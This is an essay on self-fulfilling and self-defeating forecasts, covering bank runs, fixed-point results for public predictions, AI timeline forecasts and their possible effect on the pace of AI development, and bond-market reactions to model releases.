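# Self-fulfilling forecasts of AI capability and the safety of predictive oracles

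## Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it moves the outcome towards the predicted one, and self-defeating if publishing it moves the outcome away. Economists and sociologists have argued about both kinds for about a century, because people read forecasts of prices, elections and bank failures and act on them. Both kinds matter for AI in two ways. First, investors, engineers and governments read public predictions of when AI will reach a stated capability (timeline forecasts), and their reactions could bring the date nearer or push it back. Second, some researchers want to build AI systems that only make predictions, hoping that these would be safe, but a system whose predictions people follow can already influence the world.

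The collapse of IndyMac, a $32 billion Californian savings bank, is a good first case, partly because people still disagree about it. In June 2008 Senator Charles Schumer wrote to the bank's regulators that heavy withdrawals by depositors "could leave the firm in a disastrous financial situation" (quoted in KPBS 2008). After the letter became public, depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over 11 business days, and the Office of Thrift Supervision closed the bank on July 11. In *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC* (2008), the agency gave the run as the immediate cause and dated its start to the letter's release.

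The regulator was not a neutral witness. The Treasury's inspector general later found that it should have acted against IndyMac more than two years before the closure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators ignored ills at IndyMac*. The inspector general also largely cleared Schumer. American Banker's *Report on IndyMac Cites Issues at OTS* recounts that another federal agency had spotted the bank's shortage of cash months before the letter, and that a possible investor had walked away because of its own analysis. Both accounts could be right. IndyMac may have been a weak bank with a few months left to find a buyer until the letter set off a run. But nobody knows how likely the bank was to fail that summer if nothing had been published, so it is impossible to say how much the letter mattered.

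### Merton's definition, and a looser one

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948), the sociologist who coined the term, told nearly the same story sixty years earlier about an imaginary bank. The Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms more depositors, and within two days the rumour is true. Merton thought this happens only in human affairs. Astronomers can predict the return of Halley's comet without changing its orbit. A footnote mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true.

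Merton's definition requires a self-fulfilling prophecy to begin as "a false definition of the situation" and become true only through the behaviour it provokes. The Last National Bank was solvent, but IndyMac was in distress before anyone wrote a letter, so on a strict reading the 2008 run was not a self-fulfilling prophecy. That seems wrong, since depositors emptied their accounts after hearing that depositors might do so.

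In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) raises a deeper problem with the condition, which is that sometimes no prior fact exists for the belief to get wrong. If police expect violence from an unruly crowd and charge it, and the crowd fights back, there may be no fact about whether the crowd was "really" peaceable. Biggs avoids the question by referring to beliefs that are false or arbitrary, and relies instead on a counterfactual test of whether the crowd would have gone home if the police had held back.

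Probabilities make the falsity condition more awkward still, since a forecaster who gives an event a 40% chance has asserted nothing that a single outcome could refute. It is simpler to drop the condition and ask only which way publication moved the outcome. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, does this for prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the price reads as a probability. In that account the loop is self-fulfilling when people's response to the price pushes the outcome in the direction that bears the price out, and self-defeating when it pushes the other way, whether or not the price was wrong to begin with. (Nechepurenko adds that the evidence for such effects on behaviour is mixed, and that people often overstate them.)

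Biggs keeps one further condition, that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think the belief merely reflects the facts. This seems too strict even for bank runs, since a depositor who joins the queue because others are queuing may understand that the queue itself is driving the run.

Merton's reason for caring about error still applies under the looser definition, though. After the event, the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as proof", but the outcome alone doesn't show whether the forecast caused it or would have been right anyway. Experimenters can sometimes find out, for example by telling a teacher that randomly chosen pupils have unusual promise and comparing them with their classmates at the end of the year. Nobody can run that comparison on a bank's failure or the first arrival of an AI capability, because each happens only once.

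### A small example

Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster announces for an event, and let the reaction function *g*(*p*) be the event's actual probability after people have heard *p* and reacted. The baseline is the event's probability if nobody announces a prediction. A fixed point is an announced probability that is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that *g*(*p*) = *p*.

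Now suppose that a forecaster announces the probability that a stated AI capability will arrive by a stated date. With no announcement the probability is 0.3. With an announcement it becomes

*g*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p*.

The numbers are invented and not based on data about AI. They describe a world in which high forecasts attract money and effort and low ones drive them away. If the forecaster announces a probability of 0, the real probability is still 0.2, and each increase of 0.1 in the announced probability raises the real one by 0.05.

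| Announced *p* | Real probability *g*(*p*) | Movement from the baseline of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | down, towards the forecast |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | up, away from the forecast |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | up, to exactly the forecast |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | up, towards the forecast |

In the row for 0.3, a forecaster who correctly works out what would happen if no forecast were published, and then publishes that number, is wrong by five points because publishing it changes the outcome. "Self-fulfilling" therefore describes a particular announcement and need not describe a whole reaction function. On this line, announcing 0.8 is self-fulfilling, while announcing 0.3 is mildly self-defeating. Announcing 0.8 moves the outcome a long way towards 0.8, but the forecast is still wrong, so an announcement can be self-fulfilling without being a fixed point.

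To find the fixed point, set *p* = 0.2 + 0.5*p*. Then 0.5*p* = 0.2, and *p* = 0.4. A forecaster who knows no algebra could also get there by trial. Announce 0, and the real probability turns out to be 0.2. Announce 0.2, and it becomes 0.3. Announce 0.3 and it becomes 0.35, then 0.375, and so on, with the distance to 0.4 halving each time. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves the general version for straight-line reactions. If the outcome is a fixed part plus β times the forecast, the fixed point is the fixed part divided by (1 − β), here 0.2/0.5, and each round multiplies the remaining error by β. The rounds close in on the fixed point only if β lies between −1 and 1. (The date comes only once, of course, so these rounds have to be public revisions before it, or a calculation that the forecaster does on paper.)

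### Can a public forecast be right at all?

A correct public forecast exists in the example. Scholars seriously debated for decades whether one exists in general, as a question about the limits of social science.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with authority and reach will cause economic activity that changes the outcome and invalidates the forecast (summarised in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023). He thought this problem affected predictions about the social world in general and set them apart from predictions of natural events.

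Morgenstern also illustrated the problem with a story, which Uneasy Money's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) retells. Sherlock Holmes, pursued by Moriarty, takes the train from London to Dover. He expects Moriarty to overtake him on a faster train, so he gets off at a station on the way. But a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen that and waited at the station, a cleverer Holmes would then have stayed on to Dover, and so on without end. If each man can foresee the other perfectly, there seems to be nothing definite for either to foresee.

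Karl Popper later called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the legend in which a father abandons his son because of a prophecy and so brings about the killing it foretold. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) lists Popper and Morgenstern among those who denied that correct public prediction is possible.

Two replies appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, where voters may flock to the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or rally to the predicted loser (an underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which don't affect events because the forecaster keeps them to himself. They and Simon concluded that some public prediction will come true, even though announcing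 it alters events, whenever the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump.

The proof for a single probability needs only school mathematics. It tracks the gap *g*(*p*) − *p* as *p* goes from 0 to 1, where *g* is any continuous function that turns an announced probability into an actual probability.

1. At *p* = 0 the gap is *g*(0), which cannot be negative, because no probability is.
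2. At *p* = 1 the gap is *g*(1) − 1, which cannot be positive, because no probability exceeds 1.
3. The gap therefore starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Since it never jumps, it must equal zero for some *p* along the way.
4. For that *p*, *g*(*p*) = *p*, and the forecaster can announce it and be right.

Simon's way of seeing this was to draw a square, with the announcement along the bottom and the outcome up the side, and a diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The diagonal is the set of points where announcement and outcome agree. Put a pencil anywhere on the left edge and draw to anywhere on the right edge without leaving the square or lifting the pencil, and the line has to touch the diagonal. (For forecasts of many quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem does the same job.)

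According to Palacio-Vera's *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction. On this view, a good enough theory could model reactions to the forecast along with other factors.

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which shows that a correct number exists but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster would have to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If half of the audience in the running example ignores the forecast and behaves as if none had been made, and the two halves count equally, the line becomes 0.25 + 0.25*p*, and the correct announcement falls from 0.4 to one third. A forecaster who understands AI well will therefore still announce the wrong number if she misjudges how far people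 believe her.

The mathematics has held up against several attacks, according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), and the economist John Muth later built the theory of rational expectations on it. The more lasting doubt is whether social reactions are continuous. The sociologist Richard Henshel thought they so seldom are that the result hardly ever applies. In the case of Holmes and Moriarty, a forecaster announces a probability *p* that Holmes rides to Dover. If *p* is above one half, Moriarty waits at Dover and Holmes gets off early, so the real probability is 0. If *p* is below one half, Moriarty waits at the earlier station and Holmes rides on, so it is 1. Because the real probability jumps at one half, no announcement is correct unless both men toss coins when *p* is exactly one half. With thousands of people who each change course at a slightly different value of *p*,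 the jump smooths out and the theorem applies again. Continuity is thus a fair assumption for large crowds but a doubtful one where a few actors decide the outcome.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

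A forecaster can get round the jumps by randomising. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that, however discontinuous the reaction, a forecaster can always find a randomised rule whose predictions match outcomes on average, to within a small error, using a practical amount of data and computation. But Perdomo also shows that predictions can match outcomes in this way and still be worthless. The Dover train illustrates why. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between announcing 0.49 and 0.51, Holmes rides to Dover half the time, and the announcements, rounded to 0.5, match the record perfectly. Yet they contain no information about which way he will go on any given day.

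### More than one right answer

The curve must meet the diagonal at least once, but it can do so more often. For example, an S-shaped curve that starts just above the bottom left corner can cross the diagonal three times. The curve is nearly flat at first, so the diagonal soon rises above it. The curve then turns steeply upwards and overtakes the diagonal, but flattens near the top, where the diagonal rises above it again. Each crossing is a forecast that would be correct if announced, so the forecaster has three to choose from.

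Heitzig considers a startup whose investors and staff will read a forecast of its success. The reaction function crosses the diagonal at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so any of these forecasts would be correct once announced. For example, investors and staff respond to a 10% forecast by withdrawing money and effort until 10% is accurate, and they contribute enough after a 90% forecast to make that accurate. The forecast of 0.8 is unstable because the slope there is about 1.17, so a small error grows with each round of announcement and reaction. At 0.1 and 0.9 the slope is below 1 and errors shrink. Starting from the startup's baseline of 0.4, repeated announcements pass through about 0.31 and 0.23 and fall to 0.1, without reaching the equally correct forecasts of 0.8 and 0.9.

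The curve's shape depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect most others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Their reactions make the curve slope upwards, and if it is steep enough somewhere, it can cross the diagonal several times. Drivers who avoid the road they expect everyone else to take are hermits, and their reactions make the curve slope downwards. A continuous curve that only falls meets the rising diagonal exactly once, so there is only one correct forecast, though it may be hard to find by trial and error. If *g*(*p*) = 1 − *p*, the correct forecast is 0.5, but a forecaster who starts at 0.2 and keeps revising the forecast to match the last outcome will alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

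The running example has a single fixed point because a straight line with a slope of one half can cross the diagonal only once. This result comes from the example's simple arithmetic and is not evidence that reactions to real AI forecasts also have a single fixed point.

Machine learning researchers call the same feedback performative prediction, in which a deployed model changes the data used to judge it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) defines performative stability, which is also a fixed-point condition. In the startup example, a fixed-point condition does not determine which of the three numbers to choose, because all three are correct. Whoever chooses one helps decide whether the company survives.

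The one who picks might be an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. According to Heitzig, the hope behind such designs is that a system that merely reports its beliefs cannot develop a drive to reshape the world. Developers could train an oracle to answer accurately by using a scoring rule, a formula that rewards a probability forecast according to what then happens. For instance, if the oracle gives an event probability *p*, the rule could deduct the square of (1 − *p*) if the event occurs and the square of *p* if it does not. A scoring rule is proper if honest reports score best when the reports do not influence the outcome, a condition that fails as soon as the founder and her investors act on the answer.

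## What must be true for an AI timeline forecast to bring itself about

A timeline forecast can bring itself about only if it reaches people who can affect the date. At the end of 2026, those people had plenty of forecasts to read, and most of the prominent forecasts gave earlier dates than they had a year before.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, publishes a separate forecast for each of its authors, and these forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In December 2025 its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Coding agents then improved faster than the group expected, and in April *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier. The update forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather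 lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo's median (the date by which he gives the event an even chance) went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now thought that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

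Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His forecast was "within five years" in April and three to five years in June, according to the Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026). In late November, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

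The forecasting site Metaculus pools predictions from anyone who enters one. In February 2025, the median on its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) was April 2030. By October 2025 the median had moved to October 2033. It was November 2030 in July 2026, and by late 2026 it was back at April 2030, within two weeks of its February 2025 value. Users list "The Act of forecasting changes the forecast itself" among the factors that bear on the answer.

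### The four premises

An argument that such forecasts hasten the capability needs four premises:

1. People who control resources read the forecast and believe it.
2. Believing it changes what they do.
3. What they do changes when the capability arrives.
4. The change is towards the forecast date.

In the small example, announcing 0.8 raises the real probability from 0.3 to 0.6. If any of the first three premises fails, the probability stays at 0.3. If only the fourth fails, the announcement lowers the probability below 0.3.

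People with resources plainly do come across these forecasts. On November 5 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The story was in the general news that day, in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Five days later Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts, naming METR's report as the biggest single reason, and Metaculus users then listed the new forecast as a factor in theirs. On November 19 Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of Nextgov, a site about technology in the US government, that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. (One consequence is that several forecasts agreeing with each other may amount to one piece of evidence.)

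It is less clear whether those people believe what they read, because they can choose between forecasts more than twenty years apart. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a panel in April and May 2026. The panel's AI experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a median year of 2050 if it does. The superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting world events, gave a median of 2047. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from AI company leaders.

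The wording of a question can also move the forecast date by more than a decade. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2023 about when machines would outperform humans at every task. The answers put the even-chance date 17 years away when researchers were given a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when they were given a year and asked for the probability. A reader who can choose between such different forecasts may believe whichever one suits the plans she already has.

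In that case the second premise fails, since the forecast hasn't changed what she does. She may also have better reasons to act than any forecast. OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). An investor who sees that revenue has a reason to pay for data centres whatever anyone predicts about AGI. To show that a forecast mattered, one would have to find people who had the same evidence, hadn't seen the forecast, and acted differently.

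### How far extra computing power moves the date

The third premise is the easiest to quantify, because convinced investors act in large part by paying for computing power. In April, Hassabis called computing power the biggest bottleneck, 澎湃新闻 reported. In the AI Futures Project's model, each doubling of effective compute adds the same number of points to a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.

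Suppose that effective compute normally grows by a factor *r* each year. A forecast now persuades investors to pay for extra computing power, so that effective compute jumps to 50% above its old path and then grows at the old rate. Capability will be where it would otherwise have been *s* years later, where *r*^*s* = 1.5. Taking natural logarithms gives

*s* = ln 1.5 / ln *r*.

The date therefore moves earlier by as long as ordinary growth would have taken to supply the same 50%. That is about three and a half months if *r* is 4, and two months if *r* is 12.

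The two values roughly match estimates from 2024. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla and Roldán, 2024) measured only physical computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, a reduction of nearly a factor of three a year. Multiplying the two annual factors gives 12 or a little more.

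Progress has sped up since then. METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. If capability still follows the logarithm, then scores that grow 1.9 times as fast imply that ln *r* is 1.9 times as large, so a one-off rise in spending brings capabilities forward by correspondingly less time.

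| Pace of progress | Implied yearly growth *r* | Time saved by a one-off 50% rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimates | 12 | 2.0 months |
| 1.4 times as fast (all developers) | about 32 | 1.4 months |
| 1.9 times as fast (Anthropic) | about 112 | 1.0 month |

The 112-fold yearly growth in effective compute is the growth that would explain the scores if the logarithmic relation held. Nobody has measured it, and the scores themselves are uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

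A change in the growth rate matters much more than a one-off rise, because its effect accumulates. The one-off rise saves the same two months (at *r* = 12) whether the capability is one year away or ten. But if progress becomes 1.9 times as fast, a capability that was three years away would arrive in about 19 months, 17 months sooner. If progress became just 10% faster, it would still arrive more than three months sooner.

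A forecast might change the growth rate by attracting more money each year, if suppliers could keep up. But the experts and superforecasters in METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) thought a significant acceleration in the growth of physical computing power was unlikely. They thought improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up. METR also guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic comes from AI doing part of the research. A forecast would therefore probably have its largest effect by persuading a company to automate its research sooner. But the few companies able to do this have internal evidence, so they need public forecasts least.

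These shifts in date also show how strong the reactions in the small example are. In August Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, an average increase of about 1.3 points a month. If a one-off rise in spending brings arrival forward by two months, it adds less than three points to the probability of arrival by a date in that range. The example needs 30 points to get from 0.3 to 0.6, so arrival would have to come nearly two years earlier. Kokotajlo's forecast was more concentrated, rising from 10% to 50% in ten months, but the same increase would still require arrival to come seven and a half months earlier. On either forecast, the effect of a one-off rise in spending is too small to produce a slope of one half.

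### Which way readers push

The fourth premise is questionable because the same forecast can give different readers opposite reasons to act. A company that expects powerful AI in 2027 may hurry to avoid coming second, while a government that expects the same may try to stop it. Lifland and colleagues include a plea for the industry to pause or slow down with their own forecast, and AI companies did delay some training in 2026.

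Since August, the AI Futures Project has stated that its forecast dates are conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. This condition usefully separates the technical question from the political one, but it makes the project's record a poor place to look for self-defeating forecasts. If a government read the November forecast and halted training, and 2027 passed without the predicted AI, nobody could mark the forecast wrong, because its condition would have failed. If companies read it and hurried instead, the condition would hold and the forecast might well come true. Someone who later checks the record will therefore find the cases where a forecast hastened its own fulfilment but will have to leave out those where it prevented it.

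A recommendation such as the group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out an international agreement on AI, should be judged differently from a forecast. Its publishers want it to change events, so it succeeds if governments adopt it, but adoption would not show that anyone had predicted the future correctly.

### Informed forecasts, roadmaps and promises

A forecast can also come true because the forecaster knew something. People who run AI companies see results months before the public does, and if AGI arrives on Hassabis's schedule, it will most likely be because he could foresee it. Investment may also rise after he speaks because investors are learning of the same progress from other sources. Kokotajlo and colleagues count company researchers' short timelines as some evidence, though not much, of when AGI will arrive.

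Moore's law is a harder case. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chipmaker Fairchild, observed in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component had been doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue for at least ten more years. In 1975 he revised the predicted rate to a doubling every two years. Both predictions were extrapolations. From the early 1990s, however, the American chip industry published a national roadmap, which listed the machines, materials and designs each coming generation would need and when. Firms in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined an international version at the end of the decade. A firm that makes lithography machines gains little by finishing two years before the materials are ready, so a shared date was useful even to firms that privately doubted it. Moore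 later described his law as more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, since every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted rate.

The roadmap probably was a self-fulfilling forecast by the looser definition. But it worked by dividing up the labour, which AI timelines don't do. A supplier who reads that AGI will arrive in 2028 doesn't learn what to deliver in 2027. The roadmap also didn't fix the pace. In the later 1990s chipmakers got ahead of its schedule, releasing a new generation about every two years instead of every three. By the time of the last edition, dated 2015, shrinking transistors had become slow and expensive despite the industry's long faith in the curve.

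A founder who tells investors that her company will build AGI in three years is making a promise about an outcome she partly controls. The promise may well bring AGI sooner by raising money for the work. But it can raise money and still be wrong as a forecast, because investors may be happy to fund the company even if they expect a valuable product in six years instead of three. So the money a prediction attracts is not evidence that people believed its date.

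### What track records can show

If forecasts pull events towards themselves, their track records might show it. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred. Reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

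The biggest misses were in mathematics. In 2025 Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. In software, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert three to four hours. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

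Other records are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right, but they expected three leading AI companies to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, and it was $30.4 billion. *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that real progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised their estimate to 75%. Metaculus users also expected progress too soon. At one point they forecast a weak form of human-like AI in January 2026, as The Decoder reported in *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

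Only one of the five settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) came true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This record may make company leaders look worse at forecasting than they are, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and counts one that comes true a year late as a miss. Todd would count the same prediction as only slightly too fast.

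These errors measure the gap between the announcement and the outcome. The announcement's influence is the gap between the outcome and what would have happened without it, which nobody observes. In the small example, a forecaster who announces 0.4 raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.4 and makes no error. One who announces 0.8 raises it from 0.3 to 0.6, so the forecast is 20 points too high. The company leaders' record of being slightly too fast would fit announcements like the second one, but it would fit equally well if they were informed optimists whom nobody listened to.

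Forecast errors can still be evidence against some strong claims about self-fulfilling forecasts. If the people in charge of AI spending had believed the slow forecasts, and their belief had a large effect on when AI capabilities arrived, progress should have stayed closer to those forecasts than it did. So either the slow forecasts had little effect on timing, or the people in charge of spending believed other forecasts.

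The timing of revisions is a little more informative. The date forecast on Metaculus moved later by three and a half years between February and October 2025, and the AI Futures Project published its slower model that December. METR estimates that the speed-up at Anthropic began in October 2025. Progress there therefore seems to have accelerated just as two of the best-known public forecasts were getting longer, and the forecasts shortened in 2026 once the faster progress was visible. One would expect this order if forecasters were mostly following events. The evidence is weak, though, because companies may have committed the money for 2026 while forecasts were still short, and the people who direct AI research may never have looked at Metaculus.

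## Forecasts of AI and investment

Investors can act on a forecast faster than almost any other reader. A legislature needs months to pass a law, but a fund manager who reads on Sunday that AI will ruin a company can sell its shares on Monday morning. If published forecasts about AI change what people do, financial prices should be among the first things to change. But a change in prices brings more advanced AI closer only if companies respond by building data centres or hiring researchers when they otherwise wouldn't have.

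### Bond yields around model releases

Expectations about AI should affect interest rates even on government bonds, which have no direct connection with AI. People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save for that time, and so do people who doubt that anyone will be alive then. Both groups will lend only at a higher rate. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish developed this argument for AI. Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) builds on it in a study of US Treasury bonds.

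In a simple textbook form, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

*r* = *ρ* + *λ* + *γg* − ½*γ*²*σ*².

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *λ* is the yearly probability of an event that makes savings worthless, such as human extinction, and *g* is the expected growth of consumption. *γ* measures how fast an extra dollar loses its value as a person gets richer. The last term lowers the rate because people save more as a precaution when they are less sure of future growth (when *σ* is larger). With *γ* = 2, investors who raised their growth forecast from 2% to 5% a year would want an interest rate six percentage points higher.

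The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Andrews and Farboodi measured how bond yields changed around those dates. (A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it now and holds it to the end, so it falls when the price rises.) Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. The fall tended to begin 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already seen the model. METR, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week early.

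Many other things move bond yields, so the paper estimated how often a fall like this would occur by chance. It measured yield changes around randomly drawn dates, with the same number in each calendar year as there were real releases, and repeated the exercise 5,000 times. A small p-value means that few of the random draws produced a change as extreme as the real one.

They also sorted the releases by how the Metaculus forecast for the date of the first general AI system moved. The median date moved earlier near the time of 17 releases, which they took as good news about the pace of progress, and later near the time of 13. The table gives their p-values, corrected for the number of bonds they tested.

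| Releases | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| 17 where the Metaculus date moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 13 where it moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 |

So yields fell mostly around the releases that forecasters took as good news. A second test, which keeps the real release dates and shifts the yield data backwards and forwards in time, gives weaker results. For the good-news releases, its p-value is 0.030 over the shorter window and 0.120 over the longer one. The pattern survives the removal of any single release, which matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. But the pattern can lose statistical significance if two or three well-chosen dates are removed. The evidence is decent for a sample of 30, but a sample that small limits its strength.

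Yields fell, although the formula predicts that they should rise if good news about AI is good news for growth. Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's version of the model implies that an average release lowered either investors' expectations of yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such plenty that money no longer matters) by 0.098 points. The second number is twice the first because *γ* = 2. Over 30 releases, the first explanation would mean that investors came to expect growth to be about one and a half points slower because AI kept improving. That is hard to believe, and Andrews and Farboodi call some of the model's assumptions implausible.

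Extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation either, because the price ratio between ordinary and inflation-protected Treasury bonds changed at longer maturities. Extinction would make both kinds of bond equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect that ratio.

The authors discuss several other explanations, all of which let yields fall while investors expect more growth:

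- AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares. Those who set the price of safe bonds may then expect to be poorer, even in a richer economy.
- The gains may go to wealthy households, who save much of what they receive and want somewhere safe to put it.
- Faster growth may improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, the price of insurance against a US default should have moved too, and it mostly didn't.

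None of these explains why yields fell on good news without rising on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases weren't very bad. A different Metaculus forecast, the probability of human-level AI before 2040, rose slightly on average around those 13 releases.

The study is good evidence that news about AI progress moves prices, but it is no evidence that forecasts do, because the events it examines are model releases. On those days investors and Metaculus users both learned what a new model could do, and many of the investors could try it. Over the shorter window, the change in the Metaculus date and the change in some long-term yields have a rank correlation of about 0.6, but releases that move both would produce that correlation even if bond traders did not know about Metaculus.

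It also gives little reason to think that the price movements speed AI up. Corporate bond yields fell around the good-news releases much as Treasury yields did, which makes it cheaper for companies to borrow. But a fall of 0.1 percentage points saves a company that borrows $100 billion only $100 million a year, which is unlikely to decide whether it builds a data centre. The S&P 500 and the shares of Nvidia, which sells chips to several of the leading AI companies, showed no clear pattern. A larger feedback loop is possible in theory. In a model by Ricardo Caballero that Andrews and Farboodi describe, gains on AI shares raise saving, which lowers interest rates, and low rates then help sustain both high share prices and investment in AI.

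### A work of fiction and a bad Monday

The best-known example of a published text that may have moved markets is Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). Citrini is a small investment research firm with a large following on the newsletter site Substack. It published the essay, written as a memo from June 2028, on Sunday, February 22, and introduced it as "a scenario, not a prediction".

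In the memo, American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its October 2026 peak because AI works too well. Companies replace office workers with AI agents and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them replace more workers. The replaced workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut staff to protect profits. Consumers' AI agents also shop around constantly, which ruins businesses that depend on customers' habit or inertia. DoorDash loses its customers to dozens of cheap rivals. Agents avoid card fees, which hurts Mastercard and American Express. Software companies lose sales because clients can build their own tools and, with fewer employees, need fewer licences.

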